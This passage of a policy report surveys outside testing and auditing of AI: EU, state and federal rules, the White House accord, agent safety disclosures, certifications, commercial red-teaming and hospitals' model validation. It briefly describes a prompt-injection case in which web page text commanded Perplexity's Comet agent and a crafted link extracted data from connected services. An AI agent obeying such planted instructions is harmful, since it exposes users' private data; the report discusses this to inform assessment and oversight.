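Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the promise about outside evaluators, and Meta refused to sign. Mistral had disclosed no outside testing by June 2026. It may have used one of the exceptions to that promise, or it may have commissioned tests that the public can't see, because signatories send their detailed reports to the AI Office. The Commission could not fine anyone until August, so it is too early to tell how strictly it will interpret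 the exceptions.

### Disclosure in California and New York

California's SB 53 became the first American law on frontier AI safety in September 2025. The state's Attorney General enforces it through civil penalties (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025). Any developer above the law's computing threshold must publish a basic report with each new model, covering matters such as the release date and intended uses. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must give more detail (Bloomberg Law, *Newsom Signs First-in-US AI Safety Disclosure Requirements*, 2025), including how far third-party evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks. Developers above the computing threshold but not the revenue threshold therefore have no duty to mention outside testers.

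The RAISE Act that New York legislators originally passed contained an audit requirement like the one Illinois later adopted, but it was removed after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry, according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026). The amended Act closely follows California's law.

Disclosure laws should make outside testing much easier to count. A covered company now breaks the law if its system card doesn't address outside testing, whereas before January 2026 such an omission didn't show whether any had taken place. These laws will probably do less to increase the amount of testing, because a company can comply by stating that no outsider took part. Any pressure to test more has to come from customers, journalists and investors who read the disclosures.

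The record so far can't show how strong that pressure is. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were already using outside testers when SB 53 took effect. xAI's card for Grok 4.1, which specifies no outside testers, came out two months before that date. A later xAI card that also specified none would be more informative.

### The yearly audit in Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the third state with a law of this kind, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The bill passed 110–0 in the House and 52–5 in the Senate (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The NYU centre describes fierce industry lobbying against the bill, which Anthropic and OpenAI did not join. The law's yearly audit has no equivalent in California or New York, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*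 (2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a company to hire its first auditor by 1 January 2028 or within 90 days of crossing the thresholds, whichever is later. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models. The company must give the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of anything it has published under the Act. It may require the auditor to work on its premises and forbid it to take notes or copies.

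The auditor then writes a report on whether the company has substantially complied, where it has departed from the rules, and how good its internal controls are. Within 30 days the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may redact only to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, or to comply with other laws, and it must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. These are better publication terms than METR had for GPT-5.6 Sol.

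The audit is weak because the Act mainly requires a company to publish a safety framework and follow it. A company with a demanding framework could therefore fail an audit that a company with a vague one would pass, which gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague. The framework must address ten subjects, including the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but it only has to describe the company's approach to each. The auditor doesn't have to test a model or judge whether the company's danger thresholds are sensible. This is similar to the "procedural compliance" review that Anthropic's earlier framework promised.

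Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, but the Act doesn't define "financial interest". Shares would surely count. It is unclear whether Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic would, though it probably gives Accenture more reason to want Anthropic to succeed than a small shareholding would. The company may pay the auditor as long as the fee doesn't depend on the findings.

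Under the Act, a company that skips an audit risks a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderately deep audit costs $1 million or more, so considering only the fine and the audit's cost, a company could break even by skipping one year. For a company with more than $500 million in revenue, the larger deterrent is probably a public lawsuit by the Attorney General, who alone can sue under the Act.

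The Act also protects employees who report dangers, but only if they report to the state's emergency agency, the Attorney General, a federal authority, or suitable colleagues inside the company. It does not protect reports to outside auditors. This looks like a serious omission after the dismissals at OpenAI, since auditors learn much of what they need from staff. Other whistleblower laws may cover some of these reports.

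An Illinois law can reach well beyond the state because the leading developers sell their models everywhere. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard. This seems right for disclosure, where their rules largely match. But only Illinois requires audits, so a repeal or federal override of its law would end that duty everywhere.

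### California's rules for assessors

On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two laws that regulate AI assessors, though California doesn't require any audits. SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), which are private assessors with demonstrated expertise in AI risk. IVOs may charge the companies they assess market rates but can't tie the fee to the result.

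SB 813 doesn't require anyone to hire an IVO to develop, deploy or operate AI in California. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, however, a judge or jury can consider an audit done to a standard identified under the law, although the audit doesn't settle the case. A company's lawyers might therefore recommend an audit. The same is true for companies that only use AI, so SB 813 could eventually matter to more organisations than the frontier laws do.

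Under the second law, AB 1405, anyone who offers or carries out an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with California law on AI must register first, starting in 2029. A test of whether a model can help build a weapon often wouldn't count as such an audit, so METR or Apollo Research could probably keep testing models without registering.

Registered auditors may not review their own work or assign to an audit anyone who held a relevant job at the client in the previous 12 months. Nobody working on an audit may negotiate for a job with the client until the audit ends. The successive drafts in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) show that legislators dropped a stronger rule, which would have barred auditors from joining a client for a year after the audit, and pushed the start date back from 2027 to 2029.

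Licensed accountancy firms can satisfy the independence and reporting rules by following their own professional standards. This makes sense because they already have a regulator, but it also gives large firms an easier way into the market than small specialists, who know more about dangerous capabilities.

The two laws create a supply of approved auditors before California law requires anyone to use them. MLex (2026) calls the laws a first step towards future audit requirements. The laws alone probably won't raise uptake of external audits much before 2029, but they remove one objection to mandatory audits, that nobody can tell a competent auditor from an incompetent one.

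### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would provide for licensed assessors and require their use. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it in July 2026, and the House referred it to committee on 23 July (LegiScan's *US HB9925*, 2026). It was still before Congress in late October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

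The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) places more duties on larger companies. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must undergo a yearly compliance audit on terms almost identical to those in Illinois. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, must also keep a licensed IVO on continuous assignment. The IVO must report to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time, at least every six months.

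The IVO's job is much harder than the auditor's. It must judge whether the company's precautions are adequate, so a company couldn't protect itself with a vague framework. The bill defines adequate precautions as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. There is no accepted method for that calculation, which requires estimating how likely a disaster is and how bad it would be, so two competent assessors could easily reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

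Under the bill, an IVO loses its licence if a model it approved turns out to lack adequate precautions, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This should reduce the temptation to please the client. It may also encourage IVOs to protect themselves by listing every conceivable defect, and companies can easily ignore long lists.

An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development or use. No existing American rule connects an outside assessor's finding to a power to stop a release in this way. The power to suspend would address Transformer's complaint that companies don't have to act on what testers find.

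The duty to hire an IVO starts up to a year after the government licenses the first one with spare capacity. If no qualified body applies, the duty never starts. The penalties are much heavier than under state laws because each day counts as a separate violation. A company that ignored one requirement for a year could owe $365 million.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers about catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reports, and it names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. If Congress passed the whole bill, its federal audit would probably replace the Illinois one. If Congress passed only the limits on states, the country would have no mandatory audit.

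Scott Franklin, one of the sponsors, said in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, that the bill covers only "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models", not start-ups. The $1 billion spending test mostly supports his claim, but a young company that had raised billions and had $20 million in annual revenue would fall in the "large" tier. The same company would not need an audit in Illinois, where the revenue threshold is far higher.

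### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now houses Elon Musk's AI business) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop AI models, did not sign, and neither did Mistral or any Chinese developer.

The one-page text lists four layers of protection: internal controls on models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the other three. It has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to Eastland in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. The text also says it may make sense to turn the recommendations into law later.

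The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when officials met the six companies. Under the White House statement quoted by CNA (2026), each company will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting controls in place by 31 December 2026. Each will have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027 and will aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by the same date.

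Stan (2026) notes in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* that the agreement sets no deadline for the auditors to finish anything. The companies must also hire auditors a month before they must have standards to be audited against, and they write those standards themselves. An auditor could help draft the standards in January and check compliance with them in February, a conflict of interest that AB 1405 would forbid in a California compliance audit.

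The pledge could change the most at Nvidia and SpaceX. Nvidia's safety framework contained no commitment to external audit, and xAI had named no outside testers by June. Anthropic already has a contract with Accenture, and OpenAI has its four assessors, so both may count existing contracts toward the pledge. Four weeks is very little time for a company that has no outside assessor. A consultancy or accountancy firm with spare staff could sign a contract in that time, but METR would struggle to.

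Politics may also push companies toward large consultancies. Trump administration officials distrusted the best-known safety evaluators because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slowing AI development. Eastland reports that David Sacks called outside assessments "pseudoscience". A company that wanted to please the White House would be safer hiring a large consultancy, whatever the evaluators' merits.

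Speed is the one advantage pledges have over laws. The accord will have taken three months to reach its first deadline, while Illinois's first audits come 18 months after the governor signed the law. Pledges have a weaker record on delivery, and Mistral and Z.ai had still not published the safety frameworks they promised in Seoul. The accord's six companies are more likely to hire an auditor because they have a deadline, a White House meeting and press attention, but they alone choose the auditor and decide how thorough the work will be.

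### Government access before release

In June 2026, the president ordered a voluntary program that lets the government examine frontier models before their public release, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. The firm says the order appears to be a reaction to the models' cybersecurity risks.

Developers can lawfully refuse, so the scheme's effect on testing depends on how many take part. The government also decides what to test and what to publish, so the scheme adds little to the independent assessments that companies commission or that outsiders can read.

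### Who falls inside and outside

Developers seldom publish how many operations a training run took, so some entries in the next table rely on outside estimates. The state column combines California, New York and Illinois because their thresholds match. Separate rules with different thresholds cover how employers and hospitals use AI.

| Kind of company | EU Act and code | State disclosure and audit duties | FRONTIER Act, if passed | White House Accord |
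|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Inside; signed the code | Inside | Inside, probably in the top tier | Signed |
| Meta | Inside the Act; refused to sign the code | Inside | Inside, probably in the top tier | Signed |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | Signed the safety chapter | Probably inside | Probably inside | Signed |
| Microsoft, Amazon | Signed the code | Inside if they train a model above 10²⁶ operations | Same condition | Did not sign |
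| Nvidia | Inside if it offers a model above 10²⁵ operations | Inside if it trains a model above 10²⁶ operations | Same condition | Signed |
| Mistral | Signed the code | Depends on computing and revenue | Depends on computing and spending | Did not sign |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai | Inside the Act if they offer a large enough model in the EU; did not sign the code in 2025 | Inside only if they pass both thresholds and operate in the state | Depends on computing, spending and American business | Did not sign |
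| Start-up with a model above 10²⁶ operations but little revenue | Inside | Basic report only; no audit and no duty to mention outside testers | Inside the "large" tier with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Outside |
| Small developer whose models stay below 10²⁵ operations | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Company that builds products on another developer's model | Outside unless it retrains the model on a very large scale | Usually outside | Usually outside | Outside |
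| Hospital, bank or employer that only uses AI | Outside the rules for general-purpose models | Outside | Outside | Outside; the text mentions companies "deploying" frontier models, but no such user signed |

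## Smaller labs and makers of AI products

Laws and pledges on frontier AI mostly do not cover small developers or companies that build products on someone else's model. These companies largely decide for themselves whether to invite outside testers, and few researchers have studied what they do. The best evidence is about AI agents, systems that use tools such as a browser or a company's email to carry out tasks.

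### The AI Agent Index

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 agents as they stood on 31 December 2025, selected from 95 candidates. The agents had to be general-purpose, usable without programming skills, and able to work through several steps on their own. They also had to be prominent, for example by attracting at least 10,000 Google searches or coming from a company worth $1 billion or more. These criteria exclude most start-ups and agents for a single profession, such as law.

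Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields about each agent, including one for third-party testing, audits and red-teaming. They read public documents and tried the products where they could, but ran no safety tests of their own. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only 23% replied and four of the 30 sent substantive comments. "None found" therefore means only that the researchers saw no public evidence.

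The researchers documented third-party testing for Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex. They found no information for 23 of the 30 agents. They do not explain the other four, but Claude Code must be one of them, because its entry cites a Gray Swan benchmark of attacks on agents. HubSpot's Breeze is probably another, since the company reported penetration testing by a security firm. So between three and seven agents, or 10% to 23%, had some public record of outside testing.

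The list of agents on the AI Agent Index website allows a rough comparison of large and small makers. The grouping below is not the researchers' own.

| Maker | Agents | Outside testing clearly documented |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | 10 | 3 |
| Other large technology companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, IBM, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP, ServiceNow | 7 | 0 |
| Smaller or younger companies, such as Glean, Moonshot AI, n8n, Perplexity and Zapier | 13 | 0 |

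Even if all the remaining unexplained entries belong to the bottom two groups, at least 17 of those 20 agents had no public record of outside testing. OpenAI and Anthropic may have better-documented testing because they train frontier models and publish long system cards that mention outside testers. Lack of money doesn't explain the missing records, because Microsoft and SAP could easily pay for tests. Google also trains frontier models, yet none of its three agents has clearly documented testing, perhaps partly because Google tends to mention outside assessors without naming them.

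How much companies disclose also seems to depend on the type of product. Across its eight safety fields, the Index found no public information in 44% of cases for chat agents, 60% for browser agents and 66% for enterprise agents, which automate work inside companies. Makers of enterprise agents tend to treat safety as a matter of data security and legal compliance. HubSpot, for example, lists a SOC 2 report for Breeze. In such a report, an accountancy firm examines a service company's controls, such as those protecting customer data. HubSpot published neither the methods nor the results of its penetration test.

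Ways for outsiders to report flaws are much more common than commissioned tests. Eighteen of the 30 agents had a bug bounty or at least a channel for reporting vulnerabilities. These cost little to set up, but they depend on outsiders choosing to examine the product.

The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), also found plenty of information about what agents could do and little about safety. The two editions used different criteria for choosing agents, so a change in their totals would not show whether makers had improved.

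### Smaller developers with their own models

Most companies in the AI Agent Index rely on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which outsiders have tested to some degree. A smaller company that trains its own model can't rely on that testing. MiniMax, a Shanghai company, runs its agent on its own openly available model, M2. The Index's *MiniMax Agent* entry lists eight benchmarks of the model's skill at programming, tool use and research. The Index found no safety framework, internal safety results, third-party testing or bug bounty.

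The agent from Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, tied with Manus for the least public safety information in the Index, with information in only one of the eight fields. Staufer and colleagues had two native Chinese speakers check their coverage of safety frameworks, so language is unlikely to explain all the gaps. They acknowledge that Chinese companies may follow standards without documenting this publicly.

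The researchers considered Cohere's agent North and Maestro, from the Israeli company AI21, but included neither in the final 30, so the Index has no evidence on those companies' testing. Smaller developers' written promises vary widely. Among the safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored, G42's made the strongest promise of external audits, and Cohere's framework was the weakest overall. Mistral had published no safety framework by June 2026.

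Some companies download an open model and fine-tune it on their own data. Unlike companies that rent a model, they hold the weights and can give an assessor full access without asking anyone. But the Index doesn't treat them as a group and probably leaves out many of them because it excludes specialised products, so it can't show how many give assessors that access.

### The 2023 White House pledges

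*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also compared leading developers with other AI companies, but its evidence stops at 31 December 2024. It scored the 16 companies that had signed eight voluntary commitments, including one on internal and external red-teaming. The Biden administration persuaded 15 companies to sign in 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. A new administration has since collected a different pledge from another group of companies.

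The researchers turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether the company did external red-teaming. Two of them independently scored every company on every indicator and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%. The whole team settled the rest by discussion. They accepted only material that the companies had published themselves, so undisclosed work did not count toward a score.

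| Signed | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | 69.0% |
| September 2023 | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | 44.6% |
| July 2024 | Apple | 13.3% |

OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%. The published scores contain a small error. The averages add up only if one of the companies listed at 36.7%, most likely Adobe, scored 50%.

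The first two groups both had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so the researchers doubt that extra time explains the gap. They suspect that the commitments matched the first group's existing practices better. Size is a weak explanation here too. Nvidia, IBM and Salesforce were all in the lower-scoring second group, while Inflection, a start-up, signed with the first group and scored only 36.7%. Membership of the Frontier Model Forum was more closely related to scores. Its six members took the top six places and averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies.

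These totals cover much more than outside testing. Four of the 30 indicators concerned labeling or tracing AI-generated audio and images, and companies that made no such models received full marks on them, which added about 13 percentage points to their totals. The results on testing itself were worse than the totals suggest. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had red-teaming that covered every kind of risk named in the pledge, and eight of the 16 companies scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws.

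### What a product maker inherits from the model's tests

A company that builds a product on GPT or Claude gets some benefit from every test that outsiders ran on that model, though it didn't pay for those tests and usually couldn't have arranged them. Staufer and colleagues see an advantage in so many agents depending on three families of models, because evaluators can concentrate on a handful of systems. But tests of the underlying model cover only some of what a customer would want to know.

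| Question about the product | How far tests of the underlying model answer it |
|---|---|
| Can it give expert help with a biological weapon? | Mostly, if the product uses the version that outsiders tested, with the same safeguards |
| Will it refuse harmful requests? | Partly, because the maker's instructions or retraining can change its answers |
| Can a malicious web page or email redirect it? | Partly, because this also depends on what the agent reads and how the maker filters it |
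| What damage could it do after someone redirects it? | Very little, because this depends on its tools and permissions |
| Will a person notice a mistake in time? | Very little, because the maker and the customer decide who must approve what |

Perplexity's browser, Comet, shows how giving a model new tools can make attacks more harmful. A chatbot that follows instructions hidden in a malicious web page will usually just write a bad answer, but Comet's agent can click, type and use the user's connected services without stopping for approval. In 2025, security researchers found that text on a web page could act as a command to the agent, and that an attacker could use a specially written link to extract data from the connected services.

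A test of the underlying model could have measured how often it falls for hidden instructions, but not what an attacker would gain, because that depended on what Comet could access. Perplexity had published research on defending against these attacks, but the Index found no safety evaluation specific to Comet and no third-party testing.

Building a model into a product can also make the model safer. Breeze mostly works inside a company's own databases and tools, which limits the harm it can do elsewhere. A frightening result from a test that gave a model access to the whole internet may therefore have little bearing on Breeze. Makers have to work out which results apply to their products, and many lack the staff to do so.

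Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model, its surrounding software or the way people use it can make an accurate audit misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions change. A product maker that rents a model controls only some of those conditions. Breeze, for instance, selects among OpenAI's models automatically, so a customer who read the external tests of one model might be using another.

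Safety tests of an open model apply even less once a company fine-tunes it. Retraining the model for medical advice, for example, can weaken its safeguards, though the company probably doesn't intend this, and the original tests were run before the change. The company should at least repeat the tests of refusals and jailbreaks.

Responsibility can also easily become unclear when companies build a product together. Staufer and colleagues describe a deployed Breeze agent as a joint product of HubSpot, which can't foresee every use, and its customer, which can't inspect the model. They warn that regulators and buyers may take "false assurance from model-only documentation". An outside assessor who examined the finished agent, with its tools and settings, could address much of this problem.

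### Certificates and paid red-teaming

Some product makers now pay for such assessments, mainly because their customers want them. Companies that buy software often ask suppliers for proof of good security, and showing a certificate is quicker than answering each customer's questionnaire. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, a critique by the cybersecurity executive Zeltser, calls demand from buyers the clearest reason to get AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents.

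Insurers may add to the pressure. Staff of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the start-up behind AIUC-1, discussed insurers that are beginning to exclude AI risks from cyber policies on the podcast Security & GRC Decoded. AIUC sells insurance for AI agents, so it benefits if other insurers withdraw. But Brundage and colleagues also mention insurers' outstanding requests about such exclusions and urge governments to settle them quickly.

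The main options cover different things:

| Service | What the assessor examines | Known users | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certification | How an organisation governs its AI | Anthropic, UiPath | How any particular agent behaves |
| AIUC-1 certification | One or more agents chosen by the maker | UiPath, Fieldguide, Cresta | Agents, tools and data outside the chosen scope |
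| Commercial red-teaming, for example by Gray Swan | Whether attackers can make a model or agent break its rules | OpenAI, Anthropic | The company's own decisions, and attacks that nobody tried |

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI, and independent certification bodies audit companies against it. Tamura, in *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, fairly describes the certificate as a signal to customers and regulators that a company takes AI governance seriously. An auditor can confirm that a company has a process for assessing the risks of its agents, but a customer can't learn from the certificate whether someone could trick an agent into sending out private files.

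AIUC-1, which launched in 2025, suits AI agents much better. Sensiba (2026), an accountancy firm that does the audits, says that auditors review an agent's production code, configuration and logs. AIUC runs the technical tests, which include thousands of hostile prompts. Schellman (2026), the first auditor that AIUC authorised, says that AIUC repeats the tests every quarter, and Zeltser says that the audit itself is yearly.

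The best-documented buyer is UiPath, which sells software for automating office work. AIUC put its products through more than 2,000 test scenarios, and Schellman audited the company for ISO/IEC 42001 and for AIUC-1, which UiPath had helped develop. Fieldguide, which makes AI agents for accountants and auditors, obtained the AIUC-1 certificate in May 2026 (Fieldguide, 2026). Sensiba's first audit was of Cresta, which makes AI for customer service. Customers of all three companies would have good reason to worry about an agent's mistakes.

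*AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from Fin, which makes customer-service agents, describes a stage in which companies fix weaknesses found in testing before they are certified. Certified companies get a report and a badge for their website or sales material. Fixing the weaknesses is good for users, but a buyer can't tell from the badge how the agent first performed. Those first results could be more informative about the next version, which the company will release before anyone has fixed its weaknesses.

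Zeltser's main criticisms concern independence. AIUC wrote the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Makers pick their own auditors, who compete for repeat business. AIUC also leaves "AI agent" undefined, so each maker decides which product counts and which tools the audit covers. A maker could certify a simple version of its agent and sell customers one with many more connections. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them.

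AIUC's founders answer that their insurance business gives them the opposite incentive, because AIUC would lose money if a certified agent failed. That is a good argument for agents that AIUC insures, as long as the policy covers the failure, but it doesn't apply to certified agents that AIUC doesn't insure.

Two well-known organisations have given the certificate some authority. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, lists certified companies in its public registry, but it helped develop AIUC-1, so the listing is not an independent endorsement. In October 2026, the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, announced a joint certification with AIUC, according to *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026). The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The AICPA already governs SOC 2, so it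 could supply the outside authority that Zeltser found missing, but only if it has real power over the standard and the auditors.

Commercial red-teaming is more flexible because the buyer and the tester can agree on any target. Gray Swan's sales page, *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, advertises automated attacks, more than 15,000 outside testers, and small teams chosen from the best of them. Buyers receive reproducible transcripts and a judgement of how serious each successful attack was. The page is aimed at frontier developers, companies taking models into regulated fields, and safety teams. A ten-person start-up with a customer-service bot seems a less likely customer, although it might hire a smaller testing firm.

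Gray Swan also sells training that makes an open model's safeguards harder to remove, which could be very useful to companies that release or adapt open models. But if Gray Swan then red-teamed those safeguards, it would be checking its own work, so a buyer would do better to hire another firm for the red-teaming.

Neither Gray Swan's sales page nor the announcements from Schellman and Sensiba give prices. A small company therefore has to ask for quotes to compare the options, and outsiders can't tell how many firms decided against testing because of the cost.

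These services are weakest on catastrophic risks. ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't test models, and Zeltser notes that documents alone can satisfy some of AIUC-1's requirements on safety and effects on society. Companies that build on GPT or Claude can leave the model's developer to do much of the testing for whether the model helps with biological weapons or automated hacking. MiniMax and Moonshot train their own models, so they would have to arrange such tests themselves. But the non-profit evaluators best placed to run them prioritize the most capable models.

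## Hospitals, employers and other organisations that use AI

Hospitals, banks and employers mostly use AI that someone else built. They need to know whether a system works safely with their own patients or job applicants, their records and the staff who will act on its output. A developer's tests can't show this, because a tool that did well where its maker tested it can do badly where the people or record-keeping are different.

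A well-known example is a model from Epic, the American market leader in electronic health records, that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, a paper on evaluating medical AI, the model's AUROC was only 0.63 in an external validation, far below the advertised figure. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a patient who develops a condition than to one who doesn't. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

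A deployer can check a tool itself or bring in an outside assessor. In local testing, staff run the tool on the organisation's own data and compare its predictions with what happened. An outside assessor may do the same work with less stake in the result, but usually knows less about how staff use the tool. Surveys tend not to distinguish between the two, and the medical term "external validation" adds to the confusion. It means testing a model on data that its makers did not use to build it, which a hospital's own statisticians can do.

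### Hospitals

The most detailed figures on any group of deployers come from American hospitals. The American Hospital Association surveys them every year about information technology, and since 2023 it has asked whether they test their predictive models, which estimate things such as a patient's risk of returning to hospital after discharge.

In a January 2025 paper in *Health Affairs*, Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and colleagues analysed the 2023 answers and found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 79% got models from the company that supplied their electronic records. Among the hospitals with models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers*.

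ONC, the US government's health technology office, used the same 2023 survey and reported much higher figures of 80% for accuracy and 73% for bias. The difference is mostly in how the two analyses counted. Hospitals could answer that they had tested all, most, some, few or none of their models, and ONC's headline figures include every hospital that had tested at least a few. If only hospitals that tested all or most of their models are counted, ONC's figures fall to 63% and 44%, close to Nong's. Either set of figures can be quoted fairly.

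By 2024 the stricter figures had risen to 71% for accuracy and 57% for bias. The looser ones barely changed, at 82% and 74%, so most of the improvement came from hospitals that already tested some models and began testing more. Very few hospitals said they tested nothing. Another 15% did not know whether anyone had tested their models for accuracy, and 21% did not know about bias. These answers are worrying because the person answering was supposed to be the one who knew most about the hospital's technology, typically the chief information officer.

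The next table shows ONC's 2024 results by hospital type. The figures appear to use the stricter count, since they are consistent with the national averages of 71% and 57%.

| Kind of hospital | Tested for accuracy | Tested for bias | Monitored after introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 beds | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| 100–399 beds | 75% | 61% | 61% |
| 400 beds or more | 74% | 61% | 65% |
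| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Government-owned | 53% | 43% | 48% |
| Non-profit | 72% | 55% | 56% |
| For-profit | 83% | 83% | 81% |
| Uses the leading records vendor | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Uses another records vendor | 52% | 45% | 49% |

Size makes less difference to whether a hospital tests its AI for accuracy than whether it belongs to a hospital system. The largest hospitals were only nine points ahead of the smallest, and no more likely to test than medium-sized ones. Independent hospitals were 35 points behind hospitals that belonged to a system, up from 22 points a year earlier. Testing rose from 66% to 76% among system members and fell from 44% to 41% among independent hospitals. A small hospital in a large group can use the group's data scientists, but an independent hospital has to find its own.

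The for-profit figures look oddly similar across three quite different tasks. The sample included only 222 for-profit hospitals, and many probably belong to a few chains. If each chain's head office gave the same answers for all its hospitals, a few decisions could produce the whole row.

Nong and colleagues also found that hospitals were more likely to report local testing if they built their own models, had higher profit margins or belonged to a health system, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Testing may be easier for hospitals that build a model because they have to measure its accuracy during development, so they already have the data and the staff. A hospital that buys one has to gather its predictions, match them with patients' outcomes and pay someone to analyse the results, often after the tool is already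 in use.

These associations don't show that giving a poor hospital more money would make it test its models, partly because the characteristics tend to occur together. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) compares hospitals in the 2025 survey while holding other measured characteristics constant. Among hospitals using predictive AI, members of a system were 43 percentage points more likely than independent hospitals to have built some of it themselves. Hospitals with margins in the top fifth were 15 points more likely than the rest to have done so. The comparison can't adjust for traits the survey didn't record. For example, a hospital with an unusually careful chief medical officer might both build models and test them.

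How hospitals report testing could also explain some of the gap. If a health system tests a model once and all 20 of its hospitals answer yes, the survey counts 20 hospitals as testers, even though some may have very different patients. The survey's wording allows this because it covers models tested "using data from your hospital or health system". Only about half of hospitals responded in 2024. ONC weighted the answers to adjust for differences in size, ownership and similar traits, but weighting can't correct for hospitals that didn't respond because they had no testing to report.

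The survey had no question about who did the testing. A separate question, about who was accountable for evaluating models, listed only people inside the hospital: a senior executive, committees, department leaders and IT staff. Two-thirds of hospitals named a committee or task force dedicated to predictive models, and 74% named more than one party. The 61% and 82% figures measure testing on local data by anyone, so the share of hospitals that commission external assessment could be almost anything below them.

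The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* lists possible reasons that Nong's team suggested for why hospitals skip testing: cost, lack of technical capacity, no financial incentive, a tendency to underestimate harm, and a belief that nobody requires it. Outside assessors could make up for missing technical staff, but they would add to the cost, which probably deters independent hospitals from hiring them.

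Hospitals' use of AI is also changing faster than the research on testing. By 2025, 77% of hospitals used generative AI, more than double the share a year earlier, and the most common use was software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. Richwine and colleagues report who supplied these tools but not whether anyone tested them. The older questions about testing don't suit note-drafting software well, because a sepsis model is right or wrong about a patient and a hospital can count its errors, whereas someone checking a drafted note has to look for missing and invented symptoms.

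In-house development may also become a weaker sign of technical skill, because a hospital can write prompts for a commercial model without employing anyone who could run a validation study. About half of the hospitals with AI said they had developed some of it themselves, but Richwine and colleagues think this mostly means adapting commercial models, for example by writing prompts.

### Employers and New York City's Local Law 144

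Hospitals can choose whether to audit the algorithms they use for bias, but New York City requires many employers to do so and to use an outside auditor. Local Law 144, enacted in 2021, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on 5 July 2023.

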